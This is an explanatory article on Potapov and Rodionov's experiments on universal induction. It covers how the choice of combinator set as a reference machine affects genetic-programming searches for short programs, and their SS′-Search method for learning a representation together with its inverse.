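# Potapov and Rodionov's Experiments on Universal Induction with Different Sets of Combinators

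## What is a reference machine, and why does universal induction depend on it?

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of learning from data. It explains or predicts a string of symbols by considering every program that could produce the string and favouring the short ones. Program length depends on the programming language, so the theory has to measure it in one fixed language or on one universal computer, called the reference machine. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, of the Russian AI group AIDEUS, tested how much this choice matters in practice. Their paper *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators*, presented at the 2013 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI-13), compared searches for short programs in several tiny languages that differed only in their basic symbols. Their AGI-14 paper, *Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization* (2014),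 addressed the related problem of turning a general induction method into a faster one for a single kind of task.

### Shortest programs and summed weights

Write U for the reference machine, U(p) for its output when it runs the program p, and l(p) for the length of p in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

    K_U(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

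*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) contrasts a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop can print the 9s, but a program that prints the random number has to contain the digits themselves. If a shorter program could print it, the number would have some structure and would not be random.

Kolmogorov complexity looks only at the best program. Algorithmic probability adds up all of them, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight:

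    P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),   summed over every p with U(p) = x

Ray Solomonoff, who published the theory in 1964, interpreted the formula in terms of chance. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, he defines the probability of x as the chance that the machine's output begins with x when it is fed random bits. A particular program of l bits turns up with probability 2^(−l), which gives the weights. The definition includes outputs that continue past x because data are usually the start of a longer sequence. To predict what follows x, one compares the weight of x0 with the weight of x1. Neither algorithmic probability nor Kolmogorov complexity is computable, because no procedure can tell in general which programs will ever produce an output. Using the theory therefore requires approximating it, usually by searching for short programs.

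### What changes when the machine changes

Let V be a second universal machine. Because V is universal, it can run an emulator for U: a program u such that V(up) = U(p) for every p, where up is u followed by p. Potapov and Rodionov (2012), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, give the consequence in two lines, with both sums running over the programs p for which U(p) = x:

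    P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)) = 2^l(u) · Σ 2^(−l(up))
           ≤ 2^l(u) · P_V(x)

The first line lengthens every program by l(u) bits and multiplies the sum by 2^l(u) to compensate. The second holds because programs of the form up are only some of the programs that produce x on V, and any others can only raise P_V(x). If v is a program that emulates V on U, then P_V(x) ≤ 2^l(v) · P_U(x). The same argument for shortest programs gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + l(u). None of these constants depends on x. Theorists call this result invariance, and it is the usual reason for treating the choice of machine as a detail.

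The choice of reference machine matters little if there are enough data. Solomonoff proved an upper bound on the total prediction error of algorithmic probability, measured as the expected sum, over the whole sequence, of the squared difference between the true probability of the next bit and the predicted one. The bound is ½ k ln 2, or about 0.35k, where k is the number of bits that the reference machine needs to describe the true source of the data. A machine that needs a hundred extra bits for that description raises the bound by about 35. That increase is hardly noticeable over a million bits of data, but over twenty bits it is large enough to allow a confident mistake on every one.

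Rathmanner and Hutter state the short-data problem in its bluntest form: for any short x and any finite continuation y, some universal machine predicts that y comes next. There is even a machine on which a given string, however intricate, has complexity 1. They regard such machines as contrived, and they suggest a remedy, which is to put everything one already knows in front of x so that the string is never really short. Potapov and Rodionov drew a different lesson. The data needed to drown out the constant can be extremely plentiful, and a practical learner ought to have a bias towards the world it will meet, so the dependence on the machine is a useful place to put prior information. Solomonoff took the same view. (Whether any one machine deserves to be the standard is a separate dispute.)

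In the AGI-13 paper, Potapov and Rodionov argue by analogy with evolution that the choice of reference machine matters even for a learner with no prior information to insert. Self-interpreters, programs that run other programs written in their own language, have very different lengths in different formalisms. Evolution could start only because the first self-replicators were simple enough to arise, and a learner that must find its first useful programs by chance is in a similar position.

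### Combinators as a family of machines

Comparing reference machines requires several that differ in a controlled way. Potapov and Rodionov used combinatory logic, a programming language without variables. An expression in it is either a single symbol or one expression applied to another. Application groups to the left, so Sxyz means ((Sx)y)z, and brackets mark any other grouping. Running a program means rewriting it. Wherever a combinator has enough arguments after it, its rule determines what replaces the combinator and those arguments.

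| Combinator | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K | K x y → x | drops the second argument |
| S | S x y z → x z (y z) | passes z to both x and y |
| I | I x → x | changes nothing |
| B | B x y z → x (y z) | groups the last two arguments |
| C | C x y z → x z y | swaps the last two arguments |
| W | W x y → x y y | copies the second argument |
| Y | Y x → x (Y x) | repeats its argument without end |

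Take SKKx. The rule for S, with K in the first two places, gives Kx(Kx), and the rule for K then leaves x:

    SKKx → Kx(Kx) → x

So SKK does everything that I does. The other combinators in the table are dispensable too, because S and K suffice for any computable function. The proof is a recipe known as bracket abstraction, which Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, sets out. Given an expression M that may contain a variable x, it builds an expression F without x such that Fx reduces to M:

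- If M is x itself, F is SKK.
- If x does not occur in M, F is KM, since KMx → M.
- If M is one expression N applied to another, L, first find G and H that do the job for N and L. Then F is SGH, since SGHx → Gx(Hx) → NL.

Every expression falls under one of these cases, so repeating the recipe removes all the variables. The lambda calculus, in which functions are written with variables, can express anything computable, so S and K can too. For instance, S(KS)K behaves as B, and SS(SK) behaves as W.

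The extra combinators change how many symbols it takes to write functions. One that takes a single symbol in a language with B takes four in a language without it. Potapov and Rodionov therefore treat each complete set of symbols as a separate reference machine and name it by listing its members: SK01, SKY01, SKICBW01.

The 0 and 1 in these names are data symbols. They have no reduction rules, so they remain after reduction, and erasing the brackets gives the output. For example, S10(01) reduces to 1(01)(0(01)), which reads 101001. Potapov and Rodionov's implementation reduces the leftmost combinator first, which is essential for endless strings. Starting from the inside of I(Y(01)) would unroll Y forever and never remove the I in front, so even the first symbol of the output would stay unknown.

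Here is a program for the endless string 010101… in SKICBW01:

    SWW(B(01))
    → W(B(01))(W(B(01)))            by S
    → B(01)(W(B(01)))(W(B(01)))     by W
    → 01(W(B(01))(W(B(01))))        by B

The bracket after 01 contains the expression on the second line. Two more steps produce another 01 and the same expression, and this repeats forever, giving 01(01(01(…))). If the set includes Y, the reduction takes even fewer steps, since Y(01) → 01(Y(01)).

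The combinator set SK01 does not include W, B or Y. With this set, genetic programming (a search that improves a population of programs by selection, random changes and swapping of parts) found the program SSS(SSS)(S(K(01))). It produces the first 01 after six reductions. The remaining expression has 21 symbols, so it is not a copy of the original ten-symbol program, but it still keeps producing 01.

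### One string, three prices

How far apart do these machines put the same regularity? The arithmetic below is an illustration and does not come from Potapov and Rodionov, whose search penalised long programs by an adjustable amount. Think of a program as a tree. One bit at each node marks it as an application or a symbol, and each symbol takes a further log₂ k bits to pick it out of the k in the set. A program with n symbols has n − 1 applications, so it costs

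    n(1 + log₂ k) + (n − 1) bits.

With only S and K in the set, k is 2 and the length is 3n − 1 bits, the same as in Tromp's binary code for combinators. The length doesn't have to be a whole number of bits, because it is used only to calculate the weight, 2 to the power of minus the length.

| Set | Program for 0101… | Symbols | Cost in bits | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK01 | SSS(SSS)(S(K(01))) | 10 | 39 | 1 in 550 billion |
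| SKICBW01 | SWW(B(01)) | 6 | 29 | 1 in 537 million |
| SKY01 | Y(01) | 3 | about 12 | 1 in 4,000 |

The weight differs between SK01 and SKY01 by a factor of about 2^27, or 137 million. For the three description lengths, Solomonoff's formula gives upper bounds on total squared error of about 13.5, 10 and 4.

A larger set of combinators is not always better, because each symbol takes more bits to specify when there are more to choose from. With eight symbols to choose from, SWW(B(01)) is only ten bits shorter than its SK01 counterpart, despite having four fewer symbols. Adding I, C, B and W to the set lengthens Y(01) from 12 bits to 14.5.

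Suppose the data so far are 010101 and we want to predict the next symbol. In SK01, S0(10)(10) reduces to 0(10)(10(10)), which reads 0101010. This program has six symbols and takes 23 bits. Writing out the alternative, 0101011, takes 27. Judged by these two programs, the odds in SK01 are 16 to 1 that the next symbol is 0. In SKY01, Y(01) takes 12 bits and writing out 0101011 takes 29, so the odds are 160,000 to 1. (Either figure would shrink if 0101011 had a shorter description.) Both languages can express every computable function, and both give the right prediction here, but after six characters that prediction is nearly certain in SKY01 and only fairly confident in SK01.

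More data narrow the difference. In SK01, each further character adds four bits to a spelled-out string, while the endless program stays at 39 bits. From the eleventh character on, the endless program is shorter than the spelled-out string, though shortcuts like S0(10)(10) remain competitive for somewhat longer strings.

The constants between full-scale universal machines are larger. Tromp built one machine from the lambda calculus and one from S and K, and calculated that translating a program from combinators to lambda calculus takes at most 130 bits, and the reverse at most 617. These are upper bounds, and the typical difference between the machines may be much smaller. But even the smaller bound is at least three times as long as the whole SK01 program for 0101…, so the theorem rules out very little for regularities this simple.

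The two-line proof that the constant exists does not directly apply to bare combinator sets. It puts an emulator in front of an unchanged program, which requires a machine that reads raw bits, and a combinator program is a tree with no such input. The obvious way to carry a program from SKY01 to SK01 is to replace every Y with an equivalent made of S and K. The smallest equivalent has twelve symbols, as Tromp confirmed by exhaustive computer search. Y(01) then becomes a program of 14 symbols and 55 bits, longer than the one that genetic programming found. Each Y adds the same extra length, so a program with ten Ys would grow ten times as much as a program with one.

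*Turing complete vs Turing universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a prior built on the lambda calculus guarantees only a multiplicative loss against the best computable prior, whereas Solomonoff's guarantees a constant one. Commenters disagreed, and one held that a probabilistic version of the lambda calculus is exactly equivalent to the Turing machines that Solomonoff's theory uses. Tromp's universal machines avoid the problem because each program is an expression followed by raw binary data for that expression to read. Programs in Potapov and Rodionov's sets have no such data part, and as far as the two-line proof shows, the gap between two sets could grow with program length.

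## What happened when they changed the combinators?

A program for 0101… takes 39 bits in one combinator set and 12 in another. To see how such differences affect an actual learner, Potapov and Rodionov ran the same search procedure with different combinator sets, looking for the shortest program that reproduced each of a handful of strings. Every set contained S and K, so a correct program always existed, but the search might not find it.

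### How the search works

The search stores each program as a tree, with a symbol at every node and that symbol's arguments on the branches below. It starts from a population of 2,000 mostly random programs. In each round it generates 4,000 candidates and selects the next population by fitness. The population usually settled within 500 rounds, which amounts to about two million candidates.

New candidates come from crossover, which swaps randomly chosen subtrees between two programs. For example, swapping S(S(K(SK))) from S(SSS)S(S(S(K(SK)))) with SI from S(SI)(S(S(SS)))(S(KK)) shortens the first program to S(SSS)S(SI) and puts the longer subtree in place of SI in the second. Mutation either deletes a random subtree or replaces a single symbol with a random one.

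The fitness score penalises both program length and errors in the output. Potapov and Rodionov could have derived the balance between the two penalties from a coding scheme, but because their strings contained no noise, they instead adjusted it to control the average program length.

Combinators suit this kind of search because they don't use variables. According to Briggs and O'Neill (2008), evolving functional programs with variables takes complex genetic operators, full of special cases, to avoid ill-formed programs, because code moved from one program to another may contain a variable that is undefined there. With combinators, any subtree can be moved anywhere and the program will still be valid, though it may not be useful. *Functional genetic programming with combinators* (Briggs and O'Neill, 2006) reported that the approach compared favourably with seven earlier systems on problems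 such as parity and building a queue.

Endless strings require reducing the leftmost combinator first, but this order can duplicate work. S copies its third argument, so if that argument hasn't been fully reduced, the remaining reduction has to be done twice, and repeated copying can slow a program down exponentially. Potapov and Rodionov avoided this with lazy evaluation, which reduces an argument only when the output depends on it and reuses the result. In the main experiments, any combinators left at the end counted as part of the output.

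### Repeating strings

With SK01 and a string of 18 zeros, the search reliably found programs such as S00(S00(000)), which outputs 18 zeros and stops. It found programs that output zeros forever only when the researchers lengthened the string, to as many as 80 zeros, and then in only about 27% of runs. Results for the string 0101… were similar. The search needed more than 80 symbols to find the endless program SSS(SSS)(S(K(01))), and fewer than 10% of runs found it. For 0111 repeated nine times, the search easily found programs that reproduced the string and continued it correctly for a while, but endless ones were very hard to find.

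Counting their symbols shows that the endless programs were short enough to be worthwhile for short strings. With bits counted as before, a program of n symbols in SK01 takes 4n − 1 bits.

| Target | A program the search found | Bits | Endless program | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 zeros | S00(S00(000)) | 35 | SSS(SSS)(S(K0)) | 35 |
| 28 zeros | S(S(S0))0(SS000) | 39 | SSS(SSS)(S(K0)) | 35 |
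| 0101… | S(SS1)1(S0010) | 39 | SSS(SSS)(S(K(01))) | 39 |
| 0111… | S(SS1)(S11)(S(SS)011) | 51 | SSS(SSS)(S(K(0111))) | 47 |

The endless program is never longer than the other program, and in two of the four cases it is four bits shorter, so the prior did not favor the other program. The problem was search bias, which means that genetic programming reaches some programs more easily than others of the same length.

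A likely reason is the lack of useful intermediate programs. A population can build programs like S00(S00(000)) piece by piece, with a better score at each stage. Without the inner S00, for example, that program becomes S00(000), which still outputs eight zeros. But if SSS(SSS)(S(K0)) loses the S in front of K0, it outputs a single zero followed by leftover combinators, and the search can't tell from the score that a perfect program is one symbol away. Longer strings help because programs that stop have to grow with the data, while the endless program stays at nine symbols and so has a larger advantage once the search finds it by chance.

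Potapov and Rodionov argue that missing the endless program still allows a correct prediction. Predicting the next symbol after 18 zeros means comparing the shortest program for 19 zeros with the shortest for 18 zeros and a 1. The search found a nine-symbol program for 19 zeros, S(SS0)0(0000), and a ten-symbol program for the alternative, S00(S00(000))1. The difference is four bits, which correctly favours another zero, but at odds of only 16 to 1.

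Those odds are based on only the best program for each continuation, whereas algorithmic probability would add up the weights of all the programs that produce it. The paper prints three endless programs for zeros, each with nine symbols. It also prints a second nine-symbol program for exactly 18 zeros, which yields the alternative with a 1 on the end. Including these programs doubles the odds to 32 to 1, and a full sum would include many more on both sides. Potapov and Rodionov expected the full method to give similar results but did not report testing it.

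Adding I, C, B and W made endless programs easy to find. The search produced SWW(B0) or an equivalent for 18 zeros in every run, within a few tens of rounds, and SWW(B(01)) or an equivalent for 0101… in 50 to 100 rounds. It also handled 0111… quickly, although more than 90% of the solutions were variants such as WSW(B(W011)), in which W011 stands in for 0111 at the same length. (This matters if one hopes to harvest useful combinators from past solutions, since the pattern is harder to recognise in disguise.)

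Y made the task even easier. With SKY01, the search found Y(01) in one or two rounds, at least twice as fast as with the largest set, SKICBWY01. The program is the same in both, but the larger set has nine symbols for each place instead of five, so a random choice of three symbols is nearly six times, or (9/5)³, less likely to be right. Because each round has thousands of candidates, the search needs hardly any evolution to find a program this small.

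### A block and most of its copy

The advantage of the larger sets disappeared on a harder string. This string was a block of 25 symbols, 0101100111010001100111010, followed by the block's first 20 symbols. The expected continuation is 11010, which completes the second copy.

With SK01, the search always found an exact program, and most of these programs gave the expected continuation. With SKICBW01, only about 60% of runs succeeded. With SKY01, the population quickly filled with short, wrong programs such as Y(S0011).

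The researchers call the block random, but it has structure that their programs exploit. If D stands for the eleven symbols 01100111010, the block is 01D0D. One of the SK01 solutions is S00(S10(011001(S101)0)), whose inner bracket reduces to D, so it works like this:

    S00(S10D)
    → 0(S10D)(0(S10D))            by S
    → 0(1D(0D))(0(1D(0D)))        by S, twice

This reads 01D0D01D0D, which is two copies of the block. The printed SKICBW01 solution, W0(W1(W(S(0110)(S(11)01))0)), likewise reduces to W0(W1(D0)). It outputs the same 50 symbols and then a 0, which correctly starts a third copy.

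Potapov and Rodionov observed that the solutions in the larger set are less complex, and concluded that its lower success rate must be a problem with the search. The printed programs support this observation if complexity is measured in symbols, since the SKICBW01 program has 16 and the SK01 program has 17. Measured in bits, however, the SKICBW01 program is longer, at 79 bits against 67, because each symbol takes more bits in a set of eight. The researchers took the size of the alphabet into account elsewhere in the paper. They called a program for SKSK… almost twice as simple as its 0101… counterpart, although both have ten symbols, because it uses two different symbols instead of four.

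The recount supports part of their conclusion. The search did fail, since 40% of runs missed an exact program that existed in SKICBW01. But the larger set made the target 12 bits longer rather than simpler, which lowers its prior weight by a factor of about 4,000.

The collapse with SKY01 looks different when errors are counted as part of a program's total length. S0011 reduces to 01011, so Y(S0011) repeats 01011 forever and matches 31 of the 45 symbols. One standard way to count the 14 errors is to add the bits needed to specify how many there are and where they fall, about 43 here. The program itself takes 25 bits, for a total of 68. An exact endless program, Y(0(S10D)), also takes 68 bits, so by this measure the two explain the data equally well.

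The same calculation for the other two sets gives a suggestive pattern:

| Set | Repeating 01011, plus corrections | Exact program | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK01 | 51 + 43 = 94 bits | 67 bits | exact program in every run |
| SKICBW01 | 44 + 43 = 87 bits | 79 bits | exact program in about 60% of runs |
| SKY01 | 25 + 43 = 68 bits | 68 bits | population collapsed |

The smaller the advantage of the exact program, the worse the search did. This pattern comes from calculations for three cases, and Potapov and Rodionov's own penalties may have weighed errors differently, so the match could be a coincidence. But it also fits another of their results. When they raised the penalty for errors well above the level they considered correct, the search with SKY01 did find an exact endless program. They describe Y as an "anti-heuristic" on this string. Repetition takes so little code with Y that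 a bad repeating program can outcompete a good one in the early rounds, before the search has found an exact program.

SK01 almost never produced endless programs here, though it should have if only block length mattered. Program length explains this result. The endless version, SSS(SSS)(S(K(0(S10D)))), takes 91 bits, whereas two copies take 67 and three take 75, so the data were too short to justify it.

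### Runs of zeros that grow

As Potapov and Rodionov say, methods that use much less computation can detect a regularity as simple as repetition. Their next string was 010010001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last, up to a run of six.

Fewer than 20% of runs with SK01 found an exact program, and those programs did not predict well. The paper's example is S0(SS(S(S0)0)(SS1000))1. Here SS1000 reduces to 001000, and if Q stands for that string, the complete output is

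    01 Q 1 00 Q Q 0 Q 1

The runs of zeros have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and then 3 instead of 7. The program fits copies of one fragment together so that the zeros at the joins add up to the right numbers. Because it has no rule for counting, the pattern stops when the copies run out.

With SKICBW01, about half the runs found a program like W(SIWS(B1))(WS(B0)), which continues the pattern correctly forever. The program counts by adding another B0 to the expression on each pass, before the next 1. After the first few steps, each B0 contributes one zero to the current run. This program has 11 symbols and takes 54 bits, while the SK01 program has 15 symbols and takes 59 bits. On this string, the larger set therefore gave the true rule a shorter description and made the search more likely to find it. Adding Y as well made the results worse again.

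The researchers also ran a version of this task in which the data were the combinators S and K themselves, with SKSKKSKKK… as the target. More than 75% of runs using only S and K found a program that continued the sequence correctly without end. This program has 12 symbols and takes 35 bits. When they added I, B, C and W, the search found an equivalent program with eight symbols and 36 bits about as easily. At least in this pair of results, length in bits was a better guide to difficulty than the number of symbols.

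SK01 found no exact solution for their hardest string, 010011000111…, in which the runs of zeros and ones both grow. Its best reported program makes five mistakes in 42 symbols. The only exact solution came from SKICBW, using S and K as the data and ignoring any other combinators in the output.

### The size of the experiment

Potapov and Rodionov concluded that nobody can choose the best combinator set in advance, because it depends on both the task and the search strategy. Their results support this, since SKICBW01 did better than SK01 on growing runs and worse on the long block. They also concluded that the losses from a larger set are usually much smaller than the gains, but the evidence for this is weaker, because they tested six kinds of pattern and picked both the patterns and the combinator sets by hand. In a selection with more strings like the long block, the losses could have outweighed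 the gains.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because the paper says only that the researchers ran the system "many times" on each task. A figure of 27% requires at least eleven runs, but we can't infer more than that. If one set succeeded in every run and another in 60% of them, that would be weak evidence of a real difference after ten runs each, but strong evidence after a hundred.

Franz (2015), in *Toward Tractable Universal Induction Through Recursive Program Learning*, used a more systematic set of tests: the 210 distinct sequences produced by all two-state Turing machines and the 43,295 produced by all three-state ones. His algorithm compressed all of the two-state sequences and about 80% of a random sample of 200 three-state ones. He did not compare combinator sets, but such a benchmark would remove the suspicion that a result depends on a few well-chosen strings.

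The paper's abstract states that genetic programming was much more efficient than brute force, a search through all programs in order. The paper reports that genetic programming solved some tasks that brute force could not solve in a reasonable time, and never the reverse, but it gives no running times or counts. The number of possible programs gives a rough idea of the advantage. For programs with n symbols, it is the number of ways to bracket them multiplied by kⁿ, where k is the number of available symbols. SKICBW01 has about 11 million six-symbol programs, which a computer could easily search in full, and genetic programming found SWW(B(01)) after 200,000 to 400,000 candidates. But SK01 has about 6 × 10¹⁷ programs with 17 symbols, the length of the solution for the long block, and genetic programming found one in every run with around two million candidates. The claim is therefore plausible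 for longer programs, but the advantage is modest for short ones. Briggs and O'Neill also found situations in which exhaustive enumeration works better.

Rodionov and Potapov published the code in *cl-lab*, so much of the missing detail can be recovered. The code includes the genetic search, a brute-force search and a tool that prints the reduction of any expression. Users can choose the symbol set and which combinators to ignore. A known bug causes some expressions to quickly exhaust the memory that the system allows for nested function calls.

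In *Study of solution representation language influence on efficiency of integer sequences prediction*, Potapov, Batishcheva and Voropay (2015) later tested the effect of the language on a different task, predicting integer sequences. They ran genetic programming with several limited languages and found the same trade-off. A larger language made new classes of sequences predictable, but it also made it harder to find patterns that a smaller language could already express. Adding constructions that shorten the solutions reduced this difficulty but did not eliminate it. They concluded that choosing a suitable language does not by itself solve the prediction problem.

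## Can a general search build its own faster, specialised method?

In their AGI-14 paper, Potapov and Rodionov call a well-chosen reference machine useful but insufficient, because a good combinator set shortens the programs worth finding but the search still has to find them. Levin search, the standard exhaustive method, runs all programs in parallel and gives more time to shorter ones. To find a program p that is l(p) bits long and runs for T steps, it needs a total number of steps proportional to 2^l(p) · T. A new combinator might shorten p by ten or twenty bits and let the search find a few more regularities, but each further bit of program length still doubles the number of steps.

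Practical methods avoid this slow search by being narrow. An edge detector computes a description of an image directly instead of searching for the shortest program that produces it. It can do this only because someone designed it for images. Potapov and Rodionov asked whether a general method could build such narrow methods for itself, so that it would be slow only on new kinds of data.

### One program for many strings

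An edge detector handles each image separately, although all images have something in common. Potapov and Rodionov call this kind of problem mass induction: explaining many separate strings that share a regularity, each with its own short description. The shared part is a program R, called a representation, that turns each description yᵢ into its string xᵢ. (The AGI-14 paper writes S for this program, but here S is always the combinator.)

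Potapov and Rodionov had already given a criterion for choosing R in 2012, the representational minimum description length principle. The best representation minimises

    l(R) + Σ l(yᵢ),   where yᵢ is the shortest description with R(yᵢ) = xᵢ

Sixteen strings consist of a four-symbol block written twice, such as 00010001. With a combinator M that repeats its argument (Mx → xx), the program M(0001) produces 00010001. Describing all sixteen strings this way takes up to 80 symbols, because every program includes its own M. The representation B(B(BM)) repeats the block for all sixteen. It has four symbols and each description has four, so the total is 68.

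The criterion also limits the influence of the reference machine. If u emulates machine U on machine V, then uR does on V exactly what R does on U, with the same descriptions. The extra l(u) bits count once, as part of the representation, not for each string. But strings described separately may still share information that R does not capture, which makes the total longer than the shortest joint program. As Potapov and Rodionov put it, representations trade computational complexity for algorithmic complexity.

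*MADIL* (2025) applies a similar criterion to ARC, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The criterion adds the length of a model to the length of the examples when encoded with that model. Without a model, each cell takes log₂ 10 bits, so a ten-by-ten grid takes about 332 bits, plus the bits needed to state its dimensions.

### Specialising the search for descriptions

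Suppose a program raises x to the power n by multiplying in a loop. If n is always 2, a program that computes x · x does the same job without the loop. Rewriting a program for one fixed input in this way is called specialisation. A specialiser is a program, spec, that does the rewriting automatically. Given a program p and a fixed value a for its first input, it returns a program with one input fewer:

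    spec(p, a)(x) = p(a, x)   for every x

The new program gives the same results and, if the specialiser is any good, gives them faster.

Potapov and Rodionov trace the idea of applying specialisation to AI back to Kahn (1984), in *Partial Evaluation, Programming Methodology, and Artificial Intelligence*. Kahn argued that a powerful enough specialiser could partly automate interweaving the generation of candidates with their testing. Khudobakhshov (2013), in *Metacomputations and Program-Based Knowledge Representation*, went further and described a narrow AI as a general one specialised for a given problem. Specialisation saves time if creating and running the narrow system takes less time in total than running the general one. Mass induction is a favourable case because the same specialised system can be used on many strings.

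The program to specialise here is the search for descriptions, which Potapov and Rodionov call MSearch. Given R and x, it tries every possible y until it finds the shortest one with R(y) = x. Fix R and call the specialised program R′. By the definition of specialisation, R′(x) is whatever MSearch would have found for x, and R turns that back into x. This gives their Theorem 1:

    R(R′(x)) = x,   and Σ l(R′(xᵢ)) is as small as possible

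So specialising the search produces the inverse of R whose descriptions have the shortest total length. Applying R and then R′ need not return the original description, because several descriptions may produce the same string. For example, if R runs combinator programs, S00(S00(000)) is one of at least two nine-symbol programs for 18 zeros, and R′ can return only one of them.

Potapov and Rodionov state the theorem for every x, but it can hold only for strings that R can produce. No description makes the doubling program output 00010111, so R′ has no correct output for that string. The theorem also follows almost immediately from the definitions and does not show how to construct R′. In a second theorem, applying the specialiser to itself yields a program that converts any R into its R′, but this theorem does not show how to construct that program either. Potapov and Rodionov report that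 traditional specialisation techniques guarantee only a linear speed-up, which is far too little when the search takes exponential time, and that techniques capable of larger speed-ups do not achieve them reliably.

### Searching for the inverse as well

Instead of deriving R′ from R, they searched for both. Their baseline, RSearch, tries representations and, for each one, searches for the description of every string separately. Their new method, SS′-Search, tries pairs of R and R′. It runs R′ on each string to get a description and then runs R to check that the string comes back. (The name comes from the paper's symbols for R and R′.)

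The table compares the amount of searching needed for ten strings, using invented lengths of 10 bits for R and 12 bits for R′. The joint search looks for R and all the descriptions as one long program.

| Method | Steps proportional to | Descriptions of 8 bits | Descriptions of 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint search | 2^l(R) · ∏ 2^l(yᵢ) | 10²⁷ | 10⁶³ |
| RSearch | 2^l(R) · Σ 2^l(yᵢ) | 2.6 million | 10.7 billion |
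| SS′-Search | 2^l(R) · 2^l(R′) | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |

Most of the gain over the joint search comes from handling the strings separately, which RSearch already does. SS′-Search is slightly worse than RSearch for the short descriptions and about 2,500 times better for the long ones. With these lengths, the two methods perform equally well when descriptions are about 8.7 bits long. Noisy data should favour SS′-Search, because the descriptions have to encode the noise but R′ need not be longer.

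The difference is even larger for a new string of the same kind. With R already known, RSearch must try about a million candidates to find a 20-bit description, while SS′-Search only has to run R′ once. Potapov and Rodionov consider this the method's main benefit.

### What the two searches found

These formulas describe exhaustive search, but the experiments used an extension of the genetic programming system from 2013. Each candidate had several parts, and crossover acted on each part separately. Changing only one part per round also helped. The fitness score was the total number of bits for R, the descriptions and any corrections needed to turn the output into the data. Rodionov and Potapov included both searches in *cl-lab*.

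The symbol set contained K, S, B, C and W, along with M and three more combinators:

    T x y → y x
    b f g x → g (f x)
    J a b c d → a b (a d c)

| Strings | RSearch | R from SS′-Search | R′ from SS′-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11100101, ten times | 1110, with descriptions 0101 | W110010 | J(bMJK)T |
| 16 random strings starting with 0 | nothing exact | 0 | CK |
| Doubled blocks, such as 00010001 | SSbBBM | BBB(BM) | B(SJCK) |
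| Mirrored digits, such as 159951 | failed | B(S(BST))M | JKK |
| Equal third and fourth digits, such as 307718 | failed | KBbW | BK |

The mirrored digits are the most impressive case. R′ stands directly in front of the string, without brackets, so its combinators take the digits as separate arguments:

    JKK159951
    → KK(K51)9951        by J
    → K9951              by K
    → 951                by K

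J takes the first two digits and puts them where K will discard them, and the K that remains drops one of the two 9s. The representation then restores the missing half:

    B(S(BST))M951
    → S(BST)(M9)51       by B
    → BST5(M95)1         by S
    → S(T5)(M95)1        by B
    → T51(M951)          by S
    → 15(M951)           by T
    → 15(9951)           by M

Without the brackets, this is 159951. The same steps work for any six-digit palindrome, and if the digits are random, the three-digit descriptions are as short as possible.

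RSearch seems to have failed here because a change to R can make every description wrong at once. Given ten copies of 11100101, it split each string into 1110, stored in R, and 0101, stored in each description, which takes 4 + 40 = 44 symbols. Moving the next 0 into R would be an improvement, but genetic programming would then have to repair all ten descriptions. In SS′-Search, a change to R requires a matching change only to R′. The number of candidates does not seem to explain the failure. Each string has only 1,000 possible three-digit descriptions, while the nine combinators and ten digits make about 14,000 possible three-symbol programs for R′. With the right R, finding all ten descriptions by exhaustive search would therefore be about as hard as finding R′.

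Potapov and Rodionov say that SS′-Search solved the ten-copies task, but its solution was not the shortest. R is W110010, which has seven symbols, and each of the ten descriptions is the single symbol 1, for a total of 17. The plain string 11100101 with empty descriptions needs only eight. SS′-Search may have been unable to reach that solution, because a combinator expression always contains at least one symbol and so R′ cannot return an empty one. The W doesn't make R shorter either, since the plain string 1110010 has the same length and gives the same result.

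The only regularity in the random strings was the initial 0. SS′-Search found that CK removes this 0 and that putting a 0 in front restores it. RSearch would have had to guess the other twelve symbols of every string. It instead returned representations like B(BW(BWM)(01)), which writes 0101, then the first two symbols of the description three times, then the rest of the description. The description 10111 gives 0101101010111, which has the same length as the first string in the set, 0101101101010, but the two first differ at the eighth symbol.

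Both methods handled the doubled blocks, though only in 25% of runs. Their representations look different but reduce to the same expression, B(B(BM)). The solution for equal third and fourth digits also contains unneeded combinators, since KBbW reduces at once to BW. It still works because BK turns 307718 into 30718, and BW doubles the third digit again.

SS′-Search also failed on several sets that look simple. One consisted of strings built from the blocks 1, 22 and 333, such as 1221333. Another contained runs of a single digit, such as 00, 11, 000 and 111. Potapov and Rodionov attribute such failures partly to the complexity of handling strings of varying length with combinators. With the runs, there is also a fundamental limit, because R′ takes symbols from the left and so can never replace a long run with a count. If R′00 reduces to a description made of data symbols, R′000 reduces to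 that same description followed by a 0, so each extra symbol in the string adds one to the description. The best R′ can do is save one symbol per string, with CK as R′ and M as R.

That excuse does not cover a third failure, on 491234, 568485, 278412 and similar strings, whose first and last digits are equal. A short solution exists. CK removes the first digit, and B(B(B(S(CKK)))) puts it back:

    B(B(B(S(CKK))))91234
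    → S(CKK)(9123)4      by B, three times
    → CKK4(91234)        by S
    → 4(91234)           by C and K

The pair has nine symbols, as many as the pair for mirrored digits, and the search had already found CK for the random strings. The obstacle was search bias rather than length, as with the endless programs of 2013.

### Compressing one string in stages

SS′-Search needs many strings with a common regularity. In *A theory of incremental compression*, Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019) took its idea of paired programs and applied it repeatedly to a single string. They look for a pair that shortens the string at least a little, even after counting the length of the program that restores the string. Then they treat the shorter description as new data and look for another pair.

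Growing runs, which were so hard for SK01, show how this can work. A first pair replaces a string such as 101101110… with the list of its run lengths, 1, 2, 3 and so on. A second pair replaces that list with its starting value and its length. Each step finds the new description by counting rather than by guessing.

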